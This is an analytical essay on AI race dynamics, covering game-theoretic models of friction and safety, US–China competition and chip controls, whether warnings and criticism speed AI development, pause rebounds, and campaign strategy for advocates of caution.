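Grace's games have no friction, but we can add it by subtracting an amount *F* from the payoff of any builder who meets it.

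In the arms race with friction *F*, A gets 9 − *F* from building alone and 0 from abstaining. If B builds, A gets −1 − *F* from building too and −10 from abstaining. In both cases, A does better by abstaining once *F* exceeds 9. If friction above 9 falls on A alone, A stops and B builds alone and wins the race. If it falls on both players, both stop and get 0 instead of the −1 they would each get without friction. Friction below 9 on both players stops neither and only lowers both players' payoffs.

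In the risky race, if B builds, A gets −6 − *F* from building too and −10 from abstaining, so A abstains when friction *F* is above 4. A already preferred not to build alone. B can then be sure that A won't build, and since B gets −1 from building alone and 0 from abstaining, B abstains too, even though it faces no friction.

Smaller amounts of friction also help in the risky race, because A then has to be more suspicious of B before it builds. A builds only if it thinks the probability that B will build is above (1 + *F*)/5. This threshold is 20% without friction and 60% when *F* = 2.

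### What the happier result depends on

Above all, both players have to see the danger. If the chance of disaster is *p*, a lone builder expects a payoff of 9 − 20*p*. Once A has stopped, B stops too only if that payoff is negative, which requires B's own estimate of *p* to be above 45%. If B puts the risk at 10%, it expects to gain 7 by building alone and carries on unless the friction on B itself is above 7. If A was right that the risk is 50%, the world is then in as much danger as before.

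The most troublesome rival is one that believes in the prize but not in the danger. A builder that doubts both has less reason to race. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* illustrates doubt about the prize with electricity, which made Edison rich but didn't change the balance of power between countries. Every developed country now has it. In the arms race, if a lone builder could take only 2 units from the other player, friction of just over 1 would be enough to stop a player, and its rival would gain only 1 by continuing alone.

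B also has to notice that A has stopped, and expect A to stay stopped. The result wouldn't hold if a third player built regardless. In the games, every builder has the same chance of causing a disaster, which people who fear one-sided friction would dispute. Grace says she made up the payoffs, so we can't use the thresholds of 9 and 4 to estimate how much friction a real company would tolerate.

### Builders who choose how careful to be

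Real builders choose how many precautions to take as well as whether to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice of precautions. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and *µ*, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

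Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

with full safety if this comes to 1 or more. At *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety of 50%, and five teams choose 20%. The risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity between the two teams would remove it altogether.

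If the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead. A runner-up that is less capable by an amount *Δ* can win only by being less safe than the leader by more than *Δ*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to *Δ*/*e* before the runner-up gains by undercutting it. With more teams, one is usually close behind the leader, and the risk at the same settings rises from 67% for two teams to 83% for five. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because a weak and desperate team is then less likely to win.

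If friction subtracts from a team's capability, its effect on safety depends on which teams it slows. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses 60% safety. Friction of 0.4 on the leader alone cuts its lead to 0.2 and its safety to 20%. The same friction on the runner-up alone increases the lead to 1, and the leader can be completely safe. If both teams lose 0.4, safety stays at 60% and the AI presumably arrives later, though the model doesn't include time.

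Delay that falls only on the builders who are behind can make a race safer, but critics usually target the leader first.

### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each running a company. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward by 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, while a single round paid at most 2.4.

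Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of losing everything, but this risk applied only to players who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe development half the time faced a 30% risk.

Both predictions that the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a 90% maximum were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, did take more risks.

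The other findings come from exploring the data afterwards, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest is that players copied each other, with the odds of an unsafe choice about twice as high when the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. That result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, leading players took slightly more risks.

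The experiment gives only weak support to the fear that a builder that falls behind because of friction will cut corners to catch up. But if one builder does cut corners, its rivals may well copy it, so friction on one company could make several less careful. Rivals should also copy one another's care if they can see it. The players saw every choice their opponent made, but AI companies mostly can't see their rivals' choices. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could hurt people who never entered the race.

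An earlier model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, suggests when it is worth slowing builders who cut corners. It covers a race with a big prize close at hand. When unsafe builders are 1.5 times as fast, regulation helps if their risk of a setback is between about 33% and 78%. If the risk is higher, builders learn to be careful without regulation. If it is lower, everyone does better when all builders hurry, and regulation wastes those gains. Someone who favours haste and thinks the risk is low can therefore accept the model and still oppose slowing the builders who cut corners.

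### Whether criticism stops the wrong builder

In August 2022, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked what would happen if people worried about AI shamed its builders as climate campaigners shame oil companies. He thought the shaming would mostly harm the companies most susceptible to it, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, because their staff might complain and quit. Companies just behind them, such as Facebook, cared less about safety and would take the lead. He argued that regulation had the same problem on a larger scale, since American laws don't bind China. Using made-up dates, he asked whether we would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

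If friction delays the leader by a time *d* but doesn't affect a rival that is *L* behind, the technology arrives later by *d* or *L*, whichever is shorter, assuming that nobody speeds up to recover lost time. Campaigners who press only the leader therefore can't delay the technology by more than the leader's lead over that rival.

Whether even that delay is worth having depends on how much safer each extra year makes the technology. Suppose Facebook would be twice as likely as OpenAI to cause a disaster if they both built it in the same year. A four-year delay would offset this only if safety research cut the risk by about 16% a year, while a 30-year delay would require only about 2% a year. Alexander acknowledged that the real dates might be 2030 and 2060, and that so much extra research could change the answer.

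His objection fits some kinds of friction much better than others. Resignations and staff protests fall hardest on employers whose staff care about the risks. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, its rivals were reportedly negotiating to accept them. But a zoning board considers noise and traffic, not how thoroughly a company tests its AI, so careful and careless companies have roughly the same trouble.

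Grace's main reply is that the objection assumes an arms race, and that AI may be closer to the risky game. She also tested the intuition that a careful builder must keep up, using a spreadsheet in which two builders divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, AI built without enough safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival has somewhat worse values and puts all its effort into speed. The careful builder should still put all its effort into safety, even though it then has no chance of finishing first. Half of its safety work also benefits the rival, and that benefit is worth more than the lost chance of winning. However, a hostile or secretive rival might use much less than half. Grace claims only that the right speed isn't obvious.

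She also asks who "we" are when people say that we can't slow down because of China. If the United States would gladly slow down if not for China, China is in a great position to propose that both countries do so. Countries with quite different cultures have often ended up similarly cautious without a treaty requiring it, as they did about editing human embryos.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider an arms race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind: each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then cut the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste raises several separate risks, including nuclear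 war, and leaves safety researchers less time with each generation of AI. They also cut the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a rival that is slightly behind may be hard to dominate and can steal the leader's AI or sabotage its data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this depends on their further claim that racing provokes the other side to race. On their new numbers, racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back (3 either way) and better if the rival races (1 instead of 0), so a country that couldn't influence its rival would gain nothing from restraint. Restraint is the better choice if it cuts the rival's chance of racing by more than a third. They warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, so this threshold only illustrates how much influence a country needs.

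### The United States and China

It isn't clear that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find no sign of this in its public statements or behaviour. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. They add that China may feel compelled to race if that story becomes widely believed.

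In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander describes the Chinese strategy as "fast follow". China accepts being a year or two behind on AI models, copies American advances, and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. On his account, China's leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, so they doubt both its rewards and its dangers. American restraint would neither frighten such a rival into racing nor persuade it to stop.

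Friction that falls only on American companies could still slow China down indirectly, because a follower that copies the leader has less to copy when the leader slows. This effect probably weakens as China catches up and has to make more of the advances itself.

Alexander's 2025 figures give a rough idea of how much delay the United States could take on and still lead. He put its advantage in computing power at about ten to one, worth one to two years. He estimated that the safety laws under discussion would add 1% to the cost of training a model, and perhaps another 1% if campaigners won further laws. With 2% less computing, the advantage falls to 9.8 to one, which by his conversion shortens the lead by three to six days. By the earlier estimate, the data-centre cancellations of 2025 caused a delay of between four days and five weeks, so neither the laws nor the cancellations would have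 changed who was ahead.

Alexander argues that laws that discourage schools, hospitals and small businesses from using AI could matter more, because China hopes to win through applications of AI. He also thinks some safety rules might lengthen the American lead, for example by making companies protect their models from Chinese spies.

Decisions about selling chips have a far larger effect than safety laws or zoning fights. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling China the advanced chips then under discussion would shrink the American advantage to about two to one. Converted to time at the same rate as before, that is a lead of only four to seven months. The American government has since loosened its controls several times, and Rendall and colleagues note that it now lets Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions,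 so the 2025 lead is a poor guide to the present one. A five-week delay would hardly matter to a builder two years ahead, but it would use up a quarter or more of a four-month lead.

An agreement between the two governments could impose the delay on both countries. Each would need a way to check that the other was complying, and the penalties for cheating would have to exceed the gain. In 2022 Alexander thought this sounded really hard, though he conceded it was no harder than making superintelligence safe. Limits on computing power would also weaken over time, because better algorithms let people do more with ordinary hardware. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on safety might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail. Such research need not slow either country, but it would help whichever one finished first.

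### Countries that take no side

A country can be a bystander too. According to Alexander, Chinese companies had trained their best-known models mainly on American chips, some stockpiled before the export controls and others smuggled through third countries, especially Singapore and Malaysia. The Institute for Progress projected that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, but only ten times as much if it continued at the usual rate.

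Malaysia can help China without favouring it. China needs smuggled chips, and goods pass through Malaysian ports unless somebody checks where they are going. Stricter checks would slow only China. The American bureau responsible for catching smugglers had only about $50 million a year for chip enforcement, so the ports' own checks probably matter a good deal.

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. If its factories stopped, both countries would suffer, but American companies would lose the chips that give them most of their advantage. A disruption that affects every builder can therefore still affect some much more than others. The Netherlands has a similar position in chipmaking equipment because a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML can refuse a customer in one country and still supply factories that serve the other.

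Countries that offer sites for data centres reduce delays for builders. The United Arab Emirates, for example, can supply American companies with electricity that they struggle to get at home. If American counties became much more hostile, some of the data centres they refused might go there. Decisions made in Abu Dhabi would then start to matter as much as those made in Virginia, and the delay to American builders would be shorter than the number of refusals at home suggests.

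### Questions to ask about a particular source of friction

- Which builders need this person's help or permission? A zoning board in Virginia can delay any company that wants to build there, but no company that builds elsewhere. A supplier that every builder uses can slow the whole race, provided that it refuses all of them.
- Would a careless builder feel it as much as a careful one? It would if the friction is a missing power connection. It probably wouldn't if the friction is embarrassment or a shortage of staff with scruples.
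- How does the delay compare with the lead? A delay of weeks to a builder that is years ahead leaves the order unchanged. If the delay is longer than the lead, the extra friction mostly decides who gets there first.
- Does the rival depend on the builder that has slowed? A follower that copies published research, or buys the leader's chips, will slow down to some extent as well. A rival with its own research and factories may not.
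- What does the rival believe, and what can it see? It has a reason to stop only if it thinks that building is dangerous even for the winner. It also needs evidence that the other side has really stopped, which is easier to get for a half-built data centre than for a change of plan inside a laboratory.

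## Finding where criticism or warning speeds the race up

So far the worst results for an advocate of caution have been almost no delay and a delay to the wrong builder, but critics and worried advocates can also make a technology arrive sooner. To show that they have, we need some reason to think it arrived earlier than it would have if they had kept quiet. Much of what people call backfiring doesn't meet that test, because it only cancels part of a delay.

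### Warnings that recruit builders

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an attention hazard as the risk that comes from drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and if defenders spend their time discussing viruses, he learns that viruses are more promising than explosives. Trying to suppress a subject can also draw attention to it. Margaret Thatcher tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a book Bostrom found rather dull, and it became a bestseller. Bostrom catalogued such harms but didn't estimate how common they are.

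His examples mostly involve an enemy, but warnings about AI also affected people who meant well. Anyone who warns that a machine could take over the world implies that such a machine is possible and that its builder will matter enormously. Some listeners keep away from it, and others decide they should build it first.

DeepMind, founded in 2010, found its first investor among people who took superhuman AI seriously. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, went to the Singularity Summit, a conference for believers in such AI. Legg introduced Hassabis there to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the technology, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel. The story appears in *Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*.

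According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the same history, Thiel liked DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and by late 2012 he thought it too expensive and too mainstream to invest more in. He wasn't investing out of fear, and the introduction to him mattered more because few other investors in 2010 would have wanted such a company. By 2014 Google and Facebook were bidding against each other for it, and a single investor would hardly have mattered.

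The evidence is better for OpenAI, because Elon Musk later sued it and the founders' emails became court documents. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he told Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message, in which Altman also proposed a Manhattan Project for AI and said the new lab would support all regulation.

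A month later, Altman suggested holding back a public letter on regulation until the lab was under way, according to a message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. Musk agreed to the whole plan. By November, according to emails that OpenAI has published, they intended to require the board's approval before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Musk's testimony that OpenAI exists because Google's Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk gave OpenAI at least $38 million. He was suing it for abandoning its mission, so he had a reason to stress how noble that mission had been. Altman's 2015 emails to Musk are better evidence because they predate the lawsuit, although Altman knew he was writing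 to a rich man who was worried about AI. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, adds that Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

A meeting about safety may also have sped up the race. Musk and another investor, Reid Hoffman, attended a session of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, heard the company's plans, and then backed its new rival. Hassabis, who had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single careful team, felt double-crossed.

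In 2021 several researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic, saying they wanted to put safety first. Their early investors included Jaan Tallinn, who also funds research on AI risk. Tallinn has told critics that the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, though he grants that investors who shared their worries may have helped them recruit. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in 2022 after a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. The founders of both companies feared careless AI, yet the companies were now pushing each other to move faster.

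The counter-argument is that other people would have built the same systems. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and computers were getting cheaper regardless of warnings about catastrophe. Thinking machines were already common in science fiction and introductory philosophy courses. Some people who make this argument guess that without the early warnings, AI in 2025 would have been six months to a year less advanced.

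That is a guess, but a large concession, because a speed-up of six months would be at least five times as long as the longest delay estimated earlier for the data-centre cancellations of 2025. The warnings also led to most of the research on AI safety. Without them, companies might have discovered the value of very large models later, with cheaper computers and less idea of what could go wrong. So even if the warnings brought AI forward, they may have made it safer.

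An attention hazard is most likely when the audience includes people who could build the technology but haven't yet thought of doing so. The sign is a listener who accepts the warning and then argues that somebody responsible should build it first. In 2015, a few wealthy people in California fit that description. By 2026, nearly everyone with the money to train a large model had heard the warnings, so another warning can't draw in many new companies. Governments may be the exception, since a leader who has treated AI as ordinary industrial policy could still hear about superintelligence and decide to race for it.

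### Denunciation as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that draws on a company's publicity and adds to it. The critic accepts the company's account of what its product can do and disputes only whether that is good. For example, someone who warns that an app will control how a whole country votes assumes that the app works as well as the company claims.

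Several critics of the AI industry think talk of extinction speeds the race up. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the American tobacco executives who decided in December 1953 to respond to evidence about smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. *AGI Hype* describes talk of human-level AI as marketing, a way to raise money, and a distraction from copyright and the concentration of power. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along.

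The AI Now Institute has a point about the founders of AI companies, but attracting founders is different from selling a product. If warnings about AI's danger work as advertising, they should bring in customers or investors who would otherwise have stayed away. These critics infer that effect from the industry's motives, which are poor evidence that the strategy works.

The best anecdote of a warning speeding up the race is probably GPT-2, a program that wrote passable English. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version because people might misuse it, and newspapers called it too dangerous to release. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. But Microsoft could judge the technology for itself, so the warning may not have influenced the investment. The British balloon experiment SPICE has already shown that a sequence of dates can mislead.

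Most executives have behaved as though fear were bad for business. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* recounts that Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm. Jeff Bezos has called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Altman sounded more cheerful as OpenAI grew, and an essay he published in 2024 about the coming age of AI didn't mention extinction. The heads of several AI companies returned to warnings in September 2026, when they called for a slowdown, but this seems unlikely to be a sales tactic because they were asking for limits on their own products.

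Fear could still help a small company that needs attention more than it needs calm regulators. It might also attract staff, as Tallinn suspects it did at Anthropic. The effect on customers probably depends on who would suffer the harm. A bank doesn't expect to be held liable if AI destroys civilisation, so a warning about that may only make the product sound clever. But a warning that the product leaks account numbers gives the bank a reason not to buy it.

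A reader who doubts that a warning speeds the race up can check whether it describes one company's product as uniquely powerful, and whether it mentions any harm that a buyer would have to pay for. A salesperson quoting the warning would be stronger evidence that it helps sell the product. Researchers could test the idea properly by comparing sales and funding after prominent warnings with those after ordinary product launches.

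### Sceptics who see nothing to regulate

A sceptic who thinks AI is overrated won't invest in it or leave a good job to work on it. If he is an official, he may refuse to subsidise it. An article in Tech Policy Press (2025) similarly urged policymakers not to base public policy on companies' promises of human-level AI. It cited a survey in which about three-quarters of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce such a system. AI's advances since then have weakened that case, but an official who believes it still withholds subsidies.

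The same official may see no need for a law to restrain a machine that he thinks will never be able to do what people fear. In that case his scepticism gives the builders a little less help but also removes a possible obstacle.

We can compare the two with the earlier example, in which a tenth of the researchers with transferable skills refused to work on AI and a ten-year project took about five weeks longer. Suppose that their reason was scepticism, and that the same scepticism made legislators less likely to pass a law that would have delayed the project by a year. If the chance of the law falls by *q*, the expected delay falls by 52*q* weeks. The two effects cancel when

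52*q* = 5, so *q* ≈ 0.1

A drop of ten percentage points in the law's chance of passing is enough to undo everything the sceptics achieved by staying away. If the law would have caused a delay of only a month, their support for it would hardly matter.

Withholding effort therefore matters most when a technology is young, with few backers and no law under discussion. Bostrom describes something similar as a signalling hazard, in which able researchers and their sponsors avoid a subject because it attracts cranks. General AI had that reputation in 2010, and ridicule probably kept a good deal of talent and money out of the field. It also kept people out of safety research.

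By 2026, lenders were offering AI companies tens of billions of dollars and legislators were debating AI bills. One more sceptical investor now makes little difference, but a sceptical legislator might decide a vote. Scepticism is therefore more likely to speed AI up than it was in 2010, at least when it leads people to oppose rules.

Often it doesn't. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation, rejects human-level AI as the sole focus of policy but says that highly capable models already need urgent governance. Someone with that view withholds help from the builders and still votes to restrain them. (Whether advocates of caution should form an alliance with such people is a separate question.)

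Some people deny that AI is dangerous without doubting that it will be capable. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, told a *New Yorker* writer in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". He also predicted that AI would be able to reason within two or three years. A person who holds both views contributes fully to the race and sees little reason for rules.

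A sceptic's response to a bill regulating the technology is a useful sign of whether his criticism speeds the race up. If he calls the bill a distraction and proposes nothing else, his doubts are probably helping the builders, but they may be slowing them if he asks for liability or audits of the systems already on sale.

### Builders who organise in reply

Opposition gives builders a reason to organise, and they have far more money than most of their opponents. If builders only win back the projects they lost, opposition has achieved nothing. But if they also remove rules that would have slowed them even without opposition, such as a county's power to refuse a site, opposition has sped the race up.

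Leading the Future, a campaign group supporting candidates who favoured light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It raised about $125 million that year. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group.

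These sums are small for the industry. Anthropic alone was taking in about $129 million a day at its May 2026 revenue rate, so builders could multiply their political spending many times if they thought it would work.

Criticism and warnings mostly didn't speed the race up in the 2026 elections. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well, but that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The candidates the industry backed may have lost for other reasons, and the industry's spending might do better in a year when voters are less angry with the party in power.

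A national law that stopped states from regulating AI would do more for builders than winning a few seats, because it could remove dozens of veto points at once, including some not yet used. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

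Companies have also tried to win over the places where they want to build. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to keep its data centres from raising residents' bills, and said it would stop asking towns for property tax breaks. Meta ran television advertisements about an Iowa town that had welcomed one of its data centres. Residents' objections therefore still cost Microsoft money, even if the data centre opens on time.

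When persuasion fails, developers sue. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reported in August 2026 that they had begun to win some of these cases. It put the value of the projects that opponents blocked or delayed at $156 billion for all of 2025 and $130 billion for the first three months of 2026 alone. Such totals exaggerate the effect on AI, but neither they nor the results of November's ballot measures suggest that developers' efforts had stopped the opposition from growing.

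Builders would have done some of this anyway, since large industries lobby even when nobody is protesting. Looking at what a new law removes helps distinguish a reaction to protest from ordinary lobbying. In 2025, West Virginia limited local governments' control over data centres while residents elsewhere were using that kind of control to block data centres. If many states did the same, developers could face fewer obstacles than before anyone objected.

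### Pauses that end in a jump

Some people who worry about AI oppose a pause because they expect a rebound afterward. Suppose a law bans training runs above a certain size for two years. Factories keep making chips, which companies can use to serve customers, and researchers keep finding better algorithms. When the ban ends, builders can combine the new chips and algorithms to train a far more powerful model than any before it.

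Here is an example with made-up numbers. In a normal year the hardware available for the largest training run doubles, and better algorithms double what each chip can do, so the effective size of the run grows fourfold. Now a pause freezes the largest run for *P* years, while a share *c* of the usual growth in chips and ideas continues. When the pause ends,

jump = 4^(*c* × *P*) and lasting delay = (1 − *c*) × *P*

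For a two-year pause this gives:

| Share of usual growth that continues (*c*) | Jump at the end | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 2 years |
| 50% | 4 times | 1 year |
| 100% | 16 times | None |

The bottom row is the case that opponents of a pause have in mind. Builders jump from 1 to 16 almost at once and soon reach the point where they would have been without the pause, but they don't get past it. For AI to arrive sooner than it otherwise would have, *c* has to be above 100%, meaning the pause makes people produce chips or ideas faster than usual. That could happen if companies moved all their researchers from training large models to inventing better algorithms, but it seems unlikely to last, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments.

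A jump could be dangerous even if it doesn't make AI arrive sooner. Safety researchers would lose the chance to study the models in between, and more companies might be able to afford the first run above the old limit. But the researchers would have had two extra years to prepare, and a government could raise the limit in steps instead of removing it all at once.

There are also reasons to expect *c* to be well below 100%. Companies order chips because they expect to earn money from better models, and would probably order fewer if a law kept those models off the market. Engineers learn to manage enormous training runs by managing slightly smaller ones. A ban could cover chip production too, although governments would find that harder to agree on.

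Past cases differ on whether work rebounds after a pause. Geoengineering papers surged after the taboo on the subject broke in 2006. This looks like a rebound, since climate models and computers had kept improving during the taboo, but the field started with very few papers and outdoor experiments didn't follow. American nuclear power didn't rebound, and its builders lost experience and suppliers during the decades with hardly any new orders. A short pause in AI would probably be more like the geoengineering case, because the chips and programmers would stay busy with other work.

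During the pause, chip orders and published algorithms would show whether a rebound was coming. If both keep growing at their old rates, *c* is close to 100%. If orders fall and researchers leave for other fields, most of the delay should last.

### Ranking the evidence

1. The attention hazard has the strongest evidence. Altman wrote down his reasoning at the time, and the company he proposed went on to release ChatGPT. The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence.
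2. Builders are certainly organising against their opponents, but so far they have mostly failed to win back what they lost. They would have to take away powers that states and counties already had, in enough places to outweigh the delays.
3. A rebound after a pause is likely to some degree, and the geoengineering papers may be an example. It would normally shorten the delay without making AI arrive early.
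4. Scepticism about AI's abilities could speed it up by weakening support for rules. Nobody has measured how many votes it costs them, and some sceptics support rules anyway.
5. Criti-hype comes last. Its proponents haven't shown that warnings increase sales or investment, and most executives have tried to calm people down.

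## Choosing whom to approach, what to ask and how to say it

Most Americans already worry about AI, so an advocate of caution rarely needs to persuade them to. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of adults held that view in a poll in late September. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right. Far fewer people act on their worry, and builders lose nothing if people worry without acting.

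### How many people worry, and how many act

The share of people who appear neutral depends on the question. In June 2026, 37% of Americans were equally concerned and excited about AI, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Since 2021, the middle group has shrunk by 8 points and the excited group by 9, while the concerned group has grown by 15. But when the pollster Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, only about one person in ten gave neither answer. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer when the pollster offers one. In all five, more people were negative than positive.

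These neutral people may still act, for example by sitting on a zoning board, so they aren't the same as bystanders. A bystander may be terrified of AI and never do anything about it. In September, 38% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The same month, Boudreau (2026) reported in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* that 16% named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December but still far below the share who named the cost of living.

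Marches draw a tiny fraction of the people who are worried about AI. On 21 November PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, held a rally in London. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put the turnout at around 1,000, or about one Londoner in 9,000. A report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, mentions only hundreds. Another march two weeks later also drew hundreds.

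People say they are more willing to object to a building near their home. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) found that 40% of adults would consider signing a petition against a local data centre, 28% would consider contacting an official to oppose it, and 26% would consider speaking against it at a meeting. Another 38% said they would do nothing. We should discount these answers heavily, because if a quarter of the adults in a county of 100,000 adults each spoke for three minutes, the board would have to sit for 1,250 hours.

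Most opponents also have no nearby project to object to. Fortune (2026) reported a survey in which only 8% of Americans who opposed data centres lived near one. A campaigner who wants people to attend hearings therefore needs to find out where the hearings are before deciding what to say.

### Moving people one step

Trainers in nonviolent action, notably the American activist George Lakey, use a diagram called the spectrum of allies. It sorts people into active supporters, passive supporters, neutrals, passive opponents and active opponents. Their advice is to move each group one step, because a campaign can succeed while most of its opponents still disagree with it. For an advocate of caution about AI, the steps might look like this:

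| Position | Example | One step |
|---|---|---|
| Active supporter | Someone who organises marches | Keep going, and train a second organiser |
| Passive supporter | Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast | Write to a legislator about one particular bill |
| Neutral | The electrical engineer who skips the zoning hearing | Read the proposal and ask the board a question |
| Passive opponent | An AI company employee who finds the worries overblown | Support outside testing of the company's models |
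| Active opponent | A donor to the industry's campaign groups | Stay out of one election |

Trainers often cite the Freedom Summer of 1964. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a civil rights organisation, recruited about a thousand volunteers, mostly white students from the North, to help register Black voters in Mississippi. Many of the students had sympathised from a distance. Once they were in Mississippi, their parents and friends started to pay attention too. The example illustrates the diagram well but hardly tests it, because the murder of three civil rights workers, one of them a summer volunteer, also drew national attention.

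In a technology race, the diagram can mislead a campaigner who sorts people by what they believe. An investor who thinks AI is mostly hype looks like a passive opponent of caution, because he dismisses the danger. But he is also keeping his money out of AI, and convincing him of its power may make him more likely to buy shares in it.

People can also change what they support without changing their general view of AI. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. Support fell from 21% to 14%, and the share who neither supported nor opposed them fell from 30% to 25%. Over the same months, the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country barely changed. Nearly all the respondents took part in both rounds, so differences in who was interviewed don't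 explain the shift. Campaigners would have missed it if they had asked only about AI in general instead of sorting people by conduct.

### Power that depends on cooperation

The American political scientist Gene Sharp set out the best-known theory behind this kind of campaigning in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that rulers have no power of their own because they depend on soldiers who obey, clerks who keep the files, and people who can run the railways. If enough of these people stop cooperating, the ruler can't get anything done. Most of them cooperate passively, out of habit or fear or because they have never considered refusing. Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, from mock funerals to general strikes.

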